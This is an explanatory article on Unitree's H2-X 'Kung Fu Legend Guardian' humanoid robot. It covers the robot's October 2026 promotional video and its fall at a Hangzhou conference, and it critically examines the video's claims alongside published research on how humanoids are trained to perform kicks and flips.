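# Unitree's H2-X "Kung Fu Legend Guardian" humanoid robot: the October 2026 unveiling and the fall at its live demonstration

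## Unitree, the H2 robot and the events of October 2026

The H2-X is a humanoid robot made by Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, eastern China. Unitree unveiled it on 21 October 2026 as the "Kung Fu Legend Guardian", in a one-minute video that presents it as a bodyguard and rescuer. On 22 October, an H2-X performing at a conference in Hangzhou fell while landing a side flip, and one of its lower legs came off.

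News of the fall took about two days to spread, so some accounts misdate it, but the order of events is not in doubt. 观察者网's *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha, gives the dates of events up to 23 October. Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026), published online on the afternoon of 22 October, separately dates the unveiling to the Wednesday and the conference to the Thursday.

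- 20 October 2025: Unitree launches the H2, the full-size humanoid from which it later develops the H2-X.
- 21 October 2026: Unitree releases the H2-X video. 刘 and 朱 (2026), in *秀我中国｜会功夫的机器人来了 续航8小时*, report it the same evening for the state news agency Xinhua.
- 22 October 2026: an H2-X falls at the 2026 World Physical AI Conference and Unitree Partner Ecosystem Conference in Hangzhou.
- 23 October 2026: Unitree's shares close at 624 yuan, up 20%, the most the exchange allows in a day.
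- 24 and 25 October 2026: reports of the fall spread widely.

### The company

Wang Xingxing, who is 36, founded Unitree (宇树科技) in 2016 and still runs it. The company first became known for four-legged robots. It released its first humanoid, the H1, in August 2023, according to its draft share prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026). Revenue grew more than tenfold, from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 1.7 billion yuan (about $250 million) in 2025. In the prospectus, Unitree warns investors that growth is slowing. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 68% higher than a year before, but profit excluding one-off items fell by 53%. Unitree also warns that a cooling market for rented robots could set off a price war among manufacturers.

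Much of this growth came from the G1, a smaller humanoid about 1.3 m tall and weighing about 35 kg. Global Times reported that Wang told the Hangzhou conference that 10,000 to 20,000 G1s had come off the production line since May 2024, and that he called it the world's best-selling humanoid. The top of that range looks hard to reach. Unitree shipped just over 5,500 humanoids of all models in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reported that the market research firm IDC ranked another Chinese company, AgiBot, first for the first half of 2026 with a little over 8,600 shipped, so Unitree must have shipped fewer. Unitree's total for the eighteen months to June 2026 was therefore roughly 14,000 humanoids at most.

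Unitree also says that it shipped more humanoids than anyone else in 2025, but IDC put AgiBot first that year as well, with about 5,200 of some 18,000 robots worldwide, according to CGTN (2026). That is fewer than the 5,500 credited to Unitree, so the two rankings must use different counting methods.

Unitree went public in August 2026, offering 40.45 million shares, a tenth of the total, at 150.80 yuan each to raise about 6.1 billion yuan (China Daily, *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*, 2026). Trading began on 19 August on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, and the shares opened at 1,100 yuan, more than seven times the offer price. In *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the company's value after the opening at $66 billion, up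 from $9 billion in the offering. The shares fell about 19% the next day. On 23 October they were at 624 yuan, well below the opening price but still about four times the offer price.

Unitree has always advertised its robots by having them perform. Its company profile (宇树科技, 2026) lists appearances at the opening of the 2022 Winter Olympics, in the 2023 Super Bowl pre-game show and at the 2021, 2025 and 2026 editions of the Spring Festival Gala, state television's Lunar New Year show. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company became a household name after its humanoids danced alongside human performers at the 2025 Gala. The 2026 routine added backflips and leaps over platforms.

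Unitree began showing the H2 fighting within weeks of its launch. In a video of 3 December 2025, it sparred with a G1 and lifted the smaller robot off the ground with one knee strike, according to Ngo (2025), in *China's Unitree 1.8m humanoid robot knocks out rival bot in boxing bout*. A month later Unitree showed it doing flying kicks and backflips, bursting a hanging watermelon with a spinning kick and striking sandbags of 30 and 60 kg. Wang, who was standing nearby for one of the flying kicks, visibly started and stepped back, according to Ngo (2026), in *China's Unitree six-foot humanoid robot shows off precise flying kicks*. In August 2026, two days before the listing, a video showed a new robot nicknamed "Superman", which Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) credits with a two-metre jump from a standstill. Anyone who had followed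 Unitree for a year would have found the H2-X's kicks familiar, but the suggestion that the robot might use them to protect somebody was new.

### What Unitree has published about the H2 and the H2-X

Unitree provides a detailed specification table for the H2. It has not said which of those figures, if any, carry over to the H2-X.

| | H2 | H2-X |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.82 m | not published |
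| Mass with battery | about 70 kg | not published |
| Degrees of freedom | 31 | not published |
| Maximum torque of a leg joint | 360 N·m | not published |
| Maximum torque of an arm joint | 120 N·m | not published |
| Endurance | about 3 hours | about 8 hours, standing |
| Price before tax and shipping | from $29,900 | none announced |

The H2 is the height of a fairly tall man and about the weight of an average one. It has 31 degrees of freedom, which are the independent directions in which its joints can move. A simple hinge such as an elbow has one, while a shoulder has three because it can swing forward, lift sideways and twist. The H2 has six in each leg, seven in each arm, three at the waist and two in the head.

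Joint torque is the turning force a joint's motor can exert, measured in newton-metres (N·m). One newton-metre is the effect of a force of one newton at the end of a one-metre lever. A leg joint exerting 360 N·m could hold up about 37 kg at the end of a weightless one-metre bar. An arm joint exerting 120 N·m could hold up 17 or 18 kg at the end of the H2's 69 cm reach, again ignoring the arm's weight. Unitree gives a lower payload for the arm, about 15 kg at peak and 7 kg "rated", meaning in sustained use. On its page for the H2 PLUS, a version for researchers, Unitree labels both torque figures as peak values, and an electric motor can usually hold its peak only briefly before it overheats.

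The price of $29,900 comes from eWeek's *Unitree H2* (2025). Unitree's own table lists only "Contact Sales" for the price. There is also an H2 EDU for buyers who want to write their own software. 凤凰网科技's *宇树发布H2-X"功夫传奇"机器人，这次主打"守护"* (2026) attributes a powerful Nvidia computer to the H2 in general, but Unitree's table lists it as an accessory for the EDU model alone.

Unitree has confirmed little about the H2-X beyond its name and an endurance of about eight hours. Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026) pointed out that a caption in the video ties this figure to standing time. Global Times compared it with the H2's three hours, but Unitree has not said what the H2 was doing during that time, so the comparison may overstate the improvement. The H2's 0.972-kilowatt-hour battery would last three hours at an average draw of about 320 watts and eight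 hours at about 120 watts, so a robot that only stands might reach eight hours without a bigger battery.

By 26 October, when Free Press Journal updated its article, Unitree had not announced a price or sales plan for the H2-X, or said whether its motors, joints or sensors differ from the H2's. TechRadar's *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot* said on launch day that the robot was unlikely to go on general sale. Any calculation about the H2-X therefore has to use the H2's figures, and could be wrong if Unitree has strengthened the legs or changed the weight.

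### Who buys humanoid robots

Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to IDC. China accounted for more than 19,000 of the robots. The market was worth over $740 million, or roughly $30,000 a robot, which is close to the H2's list price. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) gives the fullest account of IDC's figures.

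Few of these robots do what most people would call a job. Research and education, performance, and government data collection together took 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% in 2025. In the data collection centres, robots repeat everyday tasks to produce recordings for training AI models. The remaining 31% went to factories, shops, logistics, tourism and, for the first time in any number, private homes. Some of that 31% is also entertainment. AgiBot has more than 300 robots performing and giving tours at a theme park in Hengqin, according to Gasgoo. IDC's assessment is that humanoids in factories were mostly on demonstration lines or in trials during 2025. IT之家 does not list security work among the uses.

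Other counts of the same six months differ widely. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts worldwide shipments at a little over 22,000 robots. A Chinese industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, claims more than 40,000 for China alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The two counts presumably define a humanoid or a shipment differently. Sources agree more about the buyers than about the totals, and Counterpoint also finds that entertainment, research and data work make up more than 60%. IDC expects annual shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030, a forecast it has just raised by about half.

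### Routines, remote control and autonomy

A video of a robot blocking a knife doesn't show whether the block was scripted, directed by a person or chosen by the robot. That difference matters more to whether the H2-X can be called a guardian than any number in its specifications.

In a pre-programmed routine, the robot performs a sequence of movements that people chose beforehand. It may constantly correct its balance, which lets it handle a slightly uneven floor, but it would throw the same kick whether or not an opponent was there. In teleoperation, a person at a distance watches the scene and decides what the robot does next. The H2 comes with a manual controller, and the H2 PLUS has Nvidia software for recording demonstrations guided by a human operator. In autonomous action, the robot chooses what to do from its own perception of the scene, without an operator or script. Many events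 at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 were run this way, without remote controls, according to Xinhua. These modes are often combined. For example, an operator can press a button to start a scripted kick, and the robot then keeps itself upright.

A control policy keeps the robot upright. It is a program, usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands for the joints many times a second. Engineers often train the policy by motion tracking, in which it learns to make the robot follow a recorded movement, such as a martial artist's kick, while keeping its balance. Much of the training happens in a computer simulation, and a robot seldom behaves exactly the same way on a real floor. Engineers call this difference the simulation-to-reality gap.

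Unitree's prospectus uses a common industry analogy in which a robot's "cerebellum" is the software for balance and movement, and its "brain" is the software for understanding a scene, planning and making decisions. A robot can move very well with hardly any ability to understand or plan. More broadly, AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine is called physical AI, or embodied intelligence. A useful guardian robot would need both the cerebellum and the brain.

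In August 2026, Wang said that Unitree's robots were less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He said the "ChatGPT moment" for robots would come when they could enter an unfamiliar home and manage about 80% of tasks from spoken or written instructions alone, which he thought was two to three years away at best and perhaps ten at worst. By 22 October he was more hopeful, and told the Hangzhou conference that it could come the following year. He still described the main obstacle as the mismatch between an AI model's commands and what a real robot does, especially when it touches things, according to 观察者网. Unitree has not said whether the H2-X in the video was following a routine, obeying an operator or acting on its own.

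## What the promotional video shows and leaves out

The H2-X video lasts 61 seconds, according to Wiedza o Chinach's *Unitree H2-X* (2026), a Polish report. It has at least eight scenes, which average under eight seconds each. Shanghai Securities News's *"功夫传奇"，最长续航8小时！宇树科技，上新* (2026) quotes the opening caption, 全程实拍无加速 (roughly "real footage throughout, not sped up"). If the caption is accurate, Unitree did not animate the robot by computer or speed up the playback, but it could still have cut between takes, hidden a support or steered the robot by remote control.

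### The stunts

The robot first goes over a passenger car and lands. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 유니트리 H2-X 공개…'경호·차량 들어올리기' 시연, 최대 8시간 작동*, a Korean article that follows the opening almost shot by shot, describes a jump. 刘 and 朱 describe a forward roll over the car, and Landymore (2026), in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot*, describes a front flip. These could all be the same movement. It is unclear from these descriptions whether the robot touches the car, and a roll across the bonnet takes much less height than a flip clear over it.

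Next the robot attacks a car. 김 says it dents the door with a kick and then drives an elbow into the bonnet. Wiedza o Chinach mentions kicks and knee strikes, while Landymore says the robot punches the dent into the door. 中财网's *宇树科技发布人形机器人"H2-X"，站立续航约8小时* (2026) says it rams the door with its body. The limb matters a little because the H2's leg joints can exert three times the torque of its arm joints, so a dent from a kick isn't evidence of arm strength. Sing Tao Daily's *宇樹科技發表H2-X人型機械人 具備抬車與高續航能力* (2026) calls the door thick steel, but the outer skin of a car door is usually less than a millimetre thick, and an adult can dent one with a good kick. None of these reports identifies the car or says whether Unitree had prepared it.

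The scene then changes to a scrapyard at night, where the robot jumps from what most reports call a platform about 4 m high. 김 describes it as a red container. A standard shipping container is about 2.6 m tall, so one on the ground would be well short of 4 m, and two stacked would be over 5 m. The container may have stood on something, but the reports don't explain how anyone measured the height.

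The reports also disagree about the landing. Sing Tao Daily describes a somersault in the air and a steady landing. 刘 and 朱, Shanghai Securities News and Wiedza o Chinach all say the robot rolled after landing to cushion the impact. Their version is more likely, and less demanding, because a roll stops the robot more gradually than landing on two planted feet. The reports don't mention padding on the ground.

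The other athletic scenes show backflips, flying kicks, and series of punches and kicks in changing directions. 김 says these scenes demonstrate control in the air, stable landing and whole-body coordination, which seems right. Apart from the cars, the robot has nothing to hit and nobody to respond to. It needs to sense its own balance, but it could perform all these moves without recognising anything around it.

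### The guardian scenes

In the other scenes, the robot protects people, and the reports differ more. Free Press Journal describes it fighting off an intruder armed with a stick, probably in the "home security" scene that 中财网 mentions without describing the weapon. It is unclear from the reports whether the stick was real, whether the robot's blows landed, or whether the intruder was a dummy or an actor, who would have needed protection from a robot able to dent a car.

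In another scene the robot protects a woman from a man with a knife, but reports differ on how. Landymore calls the knifeman staged and writes that the robot scares him off. Wiedza o Chinach describes the robot standing opposite an armed attacker, 김 says it blocks his way, and Global Times says it shields a person from an attack. Only Free Press Journal says it disarms him.

Taking a knife from a moving hand requires fast perception, precise timing and usually a hand that can grip, whereas blocking someone's way only requires the robot to step forward and stay upright. Unitree has not published what hands the H2-X has. Its specification table lists no dexterous hand for the standard H2 and several optional ones for the EDU model. Free Press Journal's article also takes several of its details from other outlets, so the more modest descriptions are safer. Even if the video shows the knife leaving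 the attacker's hand, an actor could have let go of it on cue.

The two remaining scenes involve cars. In one, the robot moves a figure out of the path of an approaching car. Free Press Journal describes the robot "pulling a pedestrian away", but other accounts have it pushing the figure or throwing itself at it. Shanghai Securities News describes a dive just before a car and a doll collide. *中国最新款机器人，把外国人看呆了！但关注点却歪了* (2026), from 环球时报, the Chinese-language sister paper of Global Times, identifies the figure as a child doll and describes the robot knocking it down. The pedestrian and the child are therefore probably the same prop.

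In the other, the robot lifts the front of a car off a trapped dummy so the dummy can be pulled out. It holds the car up for a few seconds, according to the Ukrainian report *Здатний підняти автомобіль і витримати удар* (internetua.com, 2026). 环球时报 reports that the robot lifts a car weighing several tonnes, but the more careful accounts specify the front end, which means the rear wheels stay on the ground and carry part of the weight.

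This scene has its own caption, 道具实拍，仅供参考, or "filmed with props, for reference only". The dummy is obviously a prop. The car may be one too, but the caption as 环球时报 quotes it does not make this clear. Removing a car's engine and battery would make its front far lighter without changing how it looks from outside. 环球时报 also reported that Unitree had not disclosed whether the robot lifted the car unaided or with other equipment. A viewer can reasonably conclude that Unitree filmed a robot at the front of a rising car, but not that an H2-X can lift an ordinary car.

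### What Unitree told viewers

Free Press Journal reported that Unitree, in its post on X, promoted the robot's abilities to "serve and guard" and asked people to use it "safely and in a friendly manner". According to Sing Tao Daily, the company named home security and rescue after traffic accidents as the main uses. Free Press Journal, citing the Ukrainian outlet Hi-Tech, also lists firefighting among the proposed uses, but the published descriptions of the video don't mention a fire.

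Unitree also advises people to stay at least 2 to 3 m from the robot. On its H2 page, the company asks only for a "sufficient safe distance", which is less useful than a figure in metres. The figure might be based on the robot's size. The H2's thigh and calf together measure a little over a metre, so it could kick roughly that far without taking a step. If it toppled over stiffly, its head would land about 1.8 m from its feet, just inside the 2 m minimum.

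A bodyguard can't work at that distance. The woman in the knife scene, anyone pulling a victim from under the car and the child in the road would all be inside the zone Unitree tells people to leave clear. Unitree may have meant the advice only for spectators at a demonstration, where it makes sense, but the company has not published a separate rule for the person the robot protects.

Unitree also warns on its H2 page that some of the sample functions shown there are still in development and will reach users later. As far as the reports show, Unitree has not put the same warning on the guardian scenes, but the "for reference only" notice is similar. Wiedza o Chinach interprets the scenes as the direction in which Unitree wants to take its humanoids, which is probably the fairest interpretation.

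### Eight hours of standing

According to 中财网, Unitree stated on its own video channel that the claimed endurance of about eight hours applies when the robot is standing. Much of the coverage left out that condition. Global Times called the figure a "maximum operating time", 环球时报 wrote that the robot could guard a house for eight hours, and internetua.com wrote a month later that it could work that long without recharging.

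The condition makes a large difference. The H2's 972-watt-hour battery can supply an average of about 122 watts for eight hours, or 324 watts for three, to power everything on board, including the computers. The H2-X would need a battery of about 2.6 kilowatt-hours to sustain 324 watts for eight hours, and Unitree has not announced one.

Standing takes a robot little energy because its motors do almost no mechanical work, but they still need current to hold the joints against gravity, and that current heats the windings. Torque rises roughly in proportion to the current, while heat rises with the square of the current, so posture matters a lot. Suppose a 70 kg robot puts about 340 newtons through each leg. With nearly straight legs, the line of the weight might pass 2 cm from the knee joint, and the knee motor would have to hold about 7 N·m. In a deep crouch, the distance might be 20 cm and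 the torque about 70 N·m, which is ten times as much and would produce a hundred times the heat in the same motor.

Moving takes additional energy. Raising 70 kg by half a metre takes about 340 joules, so legs that do this in a third of a second put out about 1,000 watts. The robot must also speed up a limb and stop it again with every punch. RFID世界网's *宇树发布H2-X 功夫传奇* (2026), a Chinese trade report, notes that manufacturers usually measure maximum endurance with the robot static and lightly loaded, and that jumping, fighting and carrying shorten it considerably. It puts the practical endurance of most humanoids at two to four hours.

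For a guard robot, though, walking may drain the battery more than fighting. The standing robot would use those 340 joules in about three seconds, so even if the motors wasted several times as much as heat, a ten-second scuffle would use little of an eight-hour charge. If the H2's 324 watts are typical of a robot on the move, which Unitree has not confirmed, an H2-X that stood for three quarters of its shift and moved for the rest would average about 172 watts and last a little over five and a half hours. Adding 50 watts for cameras and an AI computer to a robot that only stood would shorten its battery life by about as much. Unitree has not disclosed whether the robot was watching its surroundings during the eight hours or only standing.

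### What Unitree did not disclose

None of this coverage gives the number of takes or mentions any published outtakes, failure counts or uncut recordings. "Real footage" could mean the robot made one attempt at each stunt or fifty, and the difference would matter a lot to a buyer.

Some reports have supplied missing hardware details. Монахова (2026) reports in *В Китае показали робота-телохранителя H2-X*, a Russian article from launch day, that the robot has reinforced joints. internetua.com cites Unitree as saying that the H2-X has 31 degrees of freedom. Both claims may be right, but the H2 also has 31 degrees of freedom, and a reporter could easily have carried that figure over. The missing joint details matter because stronger joints would make both the jump and the lift more plausible.

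The closest guide to the H2-X's price is that of the H2, which sells for 199,000 yuan in China, according to Shanghai Securities News. On 23 November, a month after the unveiling, internetua.com reported that the H2-X's remaining specifications were still undisclosed.

### Who or what was in control

The most important omission is how the robot was controlled, which neither 김 nor Landymore could determine. Sing Tao Daily cites industry experts who say the car rescue and bodyguard scenes were programmed for the occasion, and that the robot has no real ability to carry out a rescue or adapt in a fight. It doesn't name the experts or explain how they know. They are probably right, since Wang himself has said robots are far from being able to handle unfamiliar situations, but Unitree has not confirmed this.

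The footage can't settle the question because it shows only the robot's movements. An empty background proves little, since an operator can stand behind the camera. A well-timed block is also weak evidence. Performers in stage combat learn beforehand where the blow and the block will go, so an actor can aim a knife where he knows the robot's arm will be, making the robot appear to react to him.

To separate the possibilities, an independent tester would have to change the scene without warning and control what the operator can see and do.

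| Test | Pre-programmed routine | Teleoperation | Autonomous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker comes from a different side | The robot repeats the original movement | The operator adjusts | The robot adjusts |
| The attacker stops halfway | The robot carries on | The operator can stop it | The robot can stop itself |
| The tester cuts all radio links | The routine continues | Control by the operator ends | The robot continues to respond |
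| The operator can no longer see the scene | No change | The responses become late or wrong | No change |

No single test is enough, because a robot with several stored routines might pick the correct one when the attacker changes sides, and many robots are built to stop when they lose their radio link, whatever was controlling them. Mixed control is even harder to detect. The tester would therefore also want the robot's internal logs, matched in time with an uncut video. For an autonomous block, the logs should show the cameras detecting the knife, the software choosing a response, and then the commands going to the joints, with no outside message in between.

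A robot bodyguard would also have to recognize when someone is harmless, such as a man running up with an umbrella or a friend grabbing the client's arm as a joke. A robot that stopped every knife attack but also kicked the friend would be worse than no robot. In the published descriptions of the video, every person who approaches with a weapon is an attacker, so the robot never has to make that distinction.

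### The child in the road

The rescue of the child would be a problem even if the robot had done everything by itself. Landymore describes a slowly moving car and a robot of about 150 pounds that dives in and sends the child dummy flying onto the pavement. He warns that this would cause brain damage outside a demonstration. Simple mechanics support his concern, but he overstates the certainty, since he is a journalist giving an opinion without measurements of the impact.

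Take a robot of 70 kg diving at 3 m/s, about the speed of a jog, and a child of 20 kg, about the weight of a six-year-old. If the two move off together after the collision, momentum gives their speed:

70 × 3 ÷ (70 + 20) ≈ 2.3 m/s

If the child bounces off the robot instead, the speed could in theory reach twice that. The child would then fall, and a head that drops freely from one metre hits the ground at about 4.4 m/s, or 16 km/h, however gentle the push was. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published the speed of the dive or the weight of the doll. The doll may also make the scene look worse than it would be with a real child of the same size, because a light dummy flies further.

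The robot may still have been right to act. A car can also knock a child down and then run over them, so if the car were coming at 50 km/h, almost any shove would be worth the risk. With a slow car the choice is much closer, because the driver may have time to brake and the robot may have time to do something gentler. The robot would need to judge the car's speed, the time left and the child's size before deciding whether to push and how hard. In the video, as Landymore describes it, the robot sends the child flying, whereas a human rescuer with a moment to spare might grab the child and try to land underneath.

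## How humanoid robots learn kicks, flips and rolls

Unitree has not disclosed how it trained the H2-X, but researchers have published detailed methods for teaching humanoids the same kinds of movement, and most of them tested their work on Unitree's smaller G1. The method in *OmniXtreme* (Yunshen Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the nearest thing to the company's own account. Its co-authors include Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, and members of a laboratory that Unitree runs jointly with the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Unitree may have trained the H2-X differently, but *OmniXtreme* shows what the company could make a G1 do in February 2026.

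All the methods below are versions of motion tracking, so they begin with a recorded human movement.

### Recording a movement and fitting it to the robot

The recording usually comes from motion capture, where cameras or body-worn sensors log a performer's pose many times a second. Much of the research uses two public libraries of such recordings, LAFAN1 and AMASS. Wang and colleagues picked about 60 of the hardest movements from these and two other collections. The movements include a butterfly kick, a handstand walk and a Webster flip (a forward somersault off one foot).

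Robots can also learn from ordinary video, though it takes more effort. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, filmed people performing athletic moves and used software to reconstruct their poses in three dimensions. They then made a simulated human body imitate each reconstruction and kept only the ones it could perform, because the robot might otherwise have to copy something physically impossible. Once both feet leave the ground, a person's centre of mass has to follow a parabola, but a reconstruction from video can make it hover or jerk sideways. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), which teaches a robot kung fu from video, corrects the movement with a parabola, although a person still has to annotate ambiguous cases.

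The next step is to refit the movement to the robot, whose limbs have different proportions and joints stop at different angles. Gao and colleagues first reshaped their digital human until 12 of its body parts lined up with the G1's, then adjusted the whole movement to keep each part close to its counterpart on the robot. Matching the geometry alone tends to make the feet slide across the floor when they should be planted. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) reports that a physics-based correction removed the sliding and cut the average tracking error of the resulting policies from 103 to 87 mm. A second error measure, which presumably ignores drift across the floor, stayed at about 30 mm, so the correction seems to have improved the robot's position more than its pose.

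### Training by trial and error

The policy then learns by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which attempts are scored. At first its commands are close to random, and the simulated robot falls over. After each batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the neural network to make commands that led to higher scores more likely. A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, and they can fall millions of times without damaging a real robot.

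Engineers call the score a reward. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, use a form that Wang and colleagues later adopted:

reward = Σ weight × exp(−error² ÷ σ²) − penalties

Each term compares one aspect of the robot's movement with the recording. The constant σ sets how much error the term tolerates. Wang and colleagues used these values to train their policies for single movements:

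| What the term compares | Weight | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the torso | 0.5 | 0.3 m |
| Orientation of the torso | 0.5 | 0.4 rad (23°) |
| Positions of other body parts, relative to the torso | 1.0 | 0.3 m |
| Orientations of other body parts, relative to the torso | 1.0 | 0.4 rad |
| Speeds of the body parts | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s |
| Rotation speeds of the body parts | 1.0 | 3.14 rad/s |

Suppose every body part is 10 cm from its position in the recording. The position term is then exp(−0.1² ÷ 0.3²) = exp(−0.11) ≈ 0.89, so the robot earns 89% of the available point. At 30 cm it earns 37%, and at 60 cm only 2%. Small errors therefore lose little reward, but when errors are large, a slight improvement earns almost nothing. This makes the tolerance, σ, hard to choose. If it is too small, a policy early in training gets almost no reward for improving, and if it is too large, a trained policy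 loses very little for its remaining errors. *KungfuBot* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the tolerance automatically as the policy improves.

Perfect tracking earns five points at each step. The penalties discourage jerky commands, joints pushed past their limits and unwanted contact between body parts. The formula doesn't reward hitting anything, so a perfectly tracked kick earns all five points even if it doesn't touch a target.

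Flips need extra training techniques. Gao and colleagues found that a policy learning to jump often stayed on the ground to avoid the penalties for a bad landing. They solved this by letting the simulated robot stray up to 1.5 m from the recorded movement before an attempt ended, then gradually tightening the limit to 0.3 m. They also started attempts at random points in the movement, so that the policy could practise landing before it had mastered take-off.

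Liao and colleagues divided long recordings into one-second pieces and trained the policy more often on the pieces where the robot kept failing. The policy learned three long sequences this way within 10,000 rounds of training. Without this change, it had not learned any of the three after 30,000 rounds, because it got stuck on a cartwheel, a spinning jump or a balance.

Much of this work is now routine. *RLE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI coding agents, includes one in which the agent must train a simulated G1 to reproduce 20 seconds of dancing. It provides a ready-made training program that takes an hour.

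### From sensor readings to torque

*Extreme-RGMT* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical control policy for the G1. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the direction of gravity relative to the robot's body, the body's rotation speed, and the angle and speed of each of the 29 joints. It also receives its own recent commands and the part of the recording within about 0.2 seconds of the present moment. It outputs a correction to each joint angle in the recording.

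The policy doesn't set the motors' torque directly. A simple controller at each joint compares the target angle with the actual one 500 times a second and calculates the torque:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

The first part acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that resists fast movement. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) gives Unitree's default values for the G1's knee as Kp = 300 and Kd = 6. If the knee is 0.2 radians (about 11°) short of its target and moving towards it at 2 radians a second, the controller commands a torque of 300 × 0.2 − 6 × 2 = 48 N·m.

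Liao and colleagues prefer softer joints, because stiff ones amplify sensor noise and absorb impacts badly. Their formula, with Wang and colleagues' figures for the knee motor, gives a Kp of about 99, a third of Unitree's default. With joints this soft, the policy uses the target angle mainly to control force. To push harder against the floor, it can choose a target position that the floor stops the leg from reaching.

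### Preparing for the real robot

A policy trained in a single, unchanging simulation would learn to exploit that simulation's quirks and then fail on a physical robot, so engineers vary the simulation during training. Ma and colleagues varied floor friction from 0.10, close to that of ice, to 1.75, higher than that of most rubber soles. They removed up to 3 kg from the robot's body or added up to 6 kg, made its motors up to 20% stronger or weaker, and pushed it every one to three seconds. Wang and colleagues also delayed the commands by up to 15 milliseconds and, later in training, put steps of up to a centimetre in the robot's path.

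A policy trained for every possible floor and motor may become too cautious to jump properly. Liao and colleagues varied only the friction, the joint calibration, the torso's centre of mass and the pushes on the robot. They attribute much of their success to fast software and an accurate model of the robot.

Gao and colleagues corrected the simulator itself. They ran their policies on a real G1, recorded its movements with motion capture, and replayed the same commands in simulation, where the robot moved differently. A second neural network learned to alter the commands inside the simulator until the simulated robot moved like the real one. For instance, if the real motors were weaker than the simulated ones, the network would weaken the simulated legs. The researchers trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, then ran it on the real robot without the second network.

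A robot's motors can't exert full torque at high speed, and a simulator used to train flips needs to account for this. With a fixed torque limit, the policy would learn a take-off that the real legs couldn't perform. In Wang and colleagues' model of the G1, the knee motor can drive the joint with 111 N·m at speeds up to 14.5 radians a second. Above that speed, the limit falls linearly, reaching zero at 22.7 radians a second.

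Engineers then copy the trained network to the robot's computer and run it, often without further training. Liao and colleagues' policy calculates each set of commands in less than a millisecond, and Wang and colleagues' much larger one takes about ten milliseconds.

### How often the robots succeed

Wang and colleagues provide the most useful reliability figures. They first trained a separate policy for each movement, then trained one large network to imitate all of those policies, and finally added a small network that corrects the large network's commands to suit real motors. They tested the combined policy on a G1 and counted an attempt as a success if nobody had to intervene and no safety system stopped the robot.

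| Type of movement | Movements | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 7 | 55 | 53 (96%) |
| Handsprings | 5 | 35 | 31 (89%) |
| Martial arts | 3 | 30 | 28 (93%) |
| Breakdance | 5 | 22 | 19 (86%) |
| Other acrobatics | 4 | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| All | 24 | 157 | 143 (91%) |

The martial arts movements were a flying kick, a butterfly kick and a spinning kick. The "flips" include forward and backward rolls on the ground, which are presumably easier, so the success rate for somersaults alone may be below 96%. Even at 96%, a robot would complete ten such movements in a row only about 69% of the time, assuming each succeeds or fails independently.

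The researchers measured tracking accuracy only in simulation. On the difficult movements, the robot's joints were on average 36 mm from their recorded positions, compared with 54 mm for a policy that learned all the movements together from scratch. The success rates in simulation were 96% and 79%, respectively.

Ma and colleagues wanted a single policy that could perform acrobatics without losing the ability to walk. Their recordings lasted about three hours, of which only 17 minutes was difficult material. After general training, the policy completed over 99% of ordinary movements in simulation but only about a fifth of the acrobatic ones. The researchers then assigned 80% of the simulated robots to the difficult material and used the rest to maintain the earlier skills. This raised the success rate to 100% on Wang and colleagues' collection of acrobatics and 91% on a rougher set of recordings,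 with average joint errors of 40 and 46 mm.

They also tested Wang and colleagues' policy on both sets. On Wang and colleagues' set, it completed every movement and was slightly more accurate than the researchers' own policy, but it completed only 36% of the rougher set. The researchers had an interest in showing that a rival method did worse, but the result is plausible because Wang and colleagues had trained on cleaner recordings. An impressive flip may therefore depend heavily on how people prepared the training data.

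Ma and colleagues had a physical G1 perform four recorded acrobatic movements five times each, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. They then had the robot copy the live movements of a person in a sensor suit. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts at a standing tucked flip, a running side flip, a twisting kick and a body twist in the air, and in all 20 attempts at ordinary movements such as walking and crawling. The researchers don't give a separate success rate for the side flip, the kind of movement that an H2-X failed to land in Hangzhou. Their experiment also shows that a robot performing acrobatics could be teleoperated by a person doing the same movements off camera.

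Other studies show a wider range of movements but give less information about reliability. Liao and colleagues' policies followed 25 long motion recordings to the end in simulation, and the researchers tested 29 difficult excerpts on a G1, including two cartwheels in a row and a jump with a full turn. The robot repeated a side kick five times without getting worse, but the researchers don't report its overall failure rate. The *KungfuBot* project page shows a G1 performing jump kicks, roundhouse kicks, back kicks and a fighting combination, a repertoire similar to the H2-X's.

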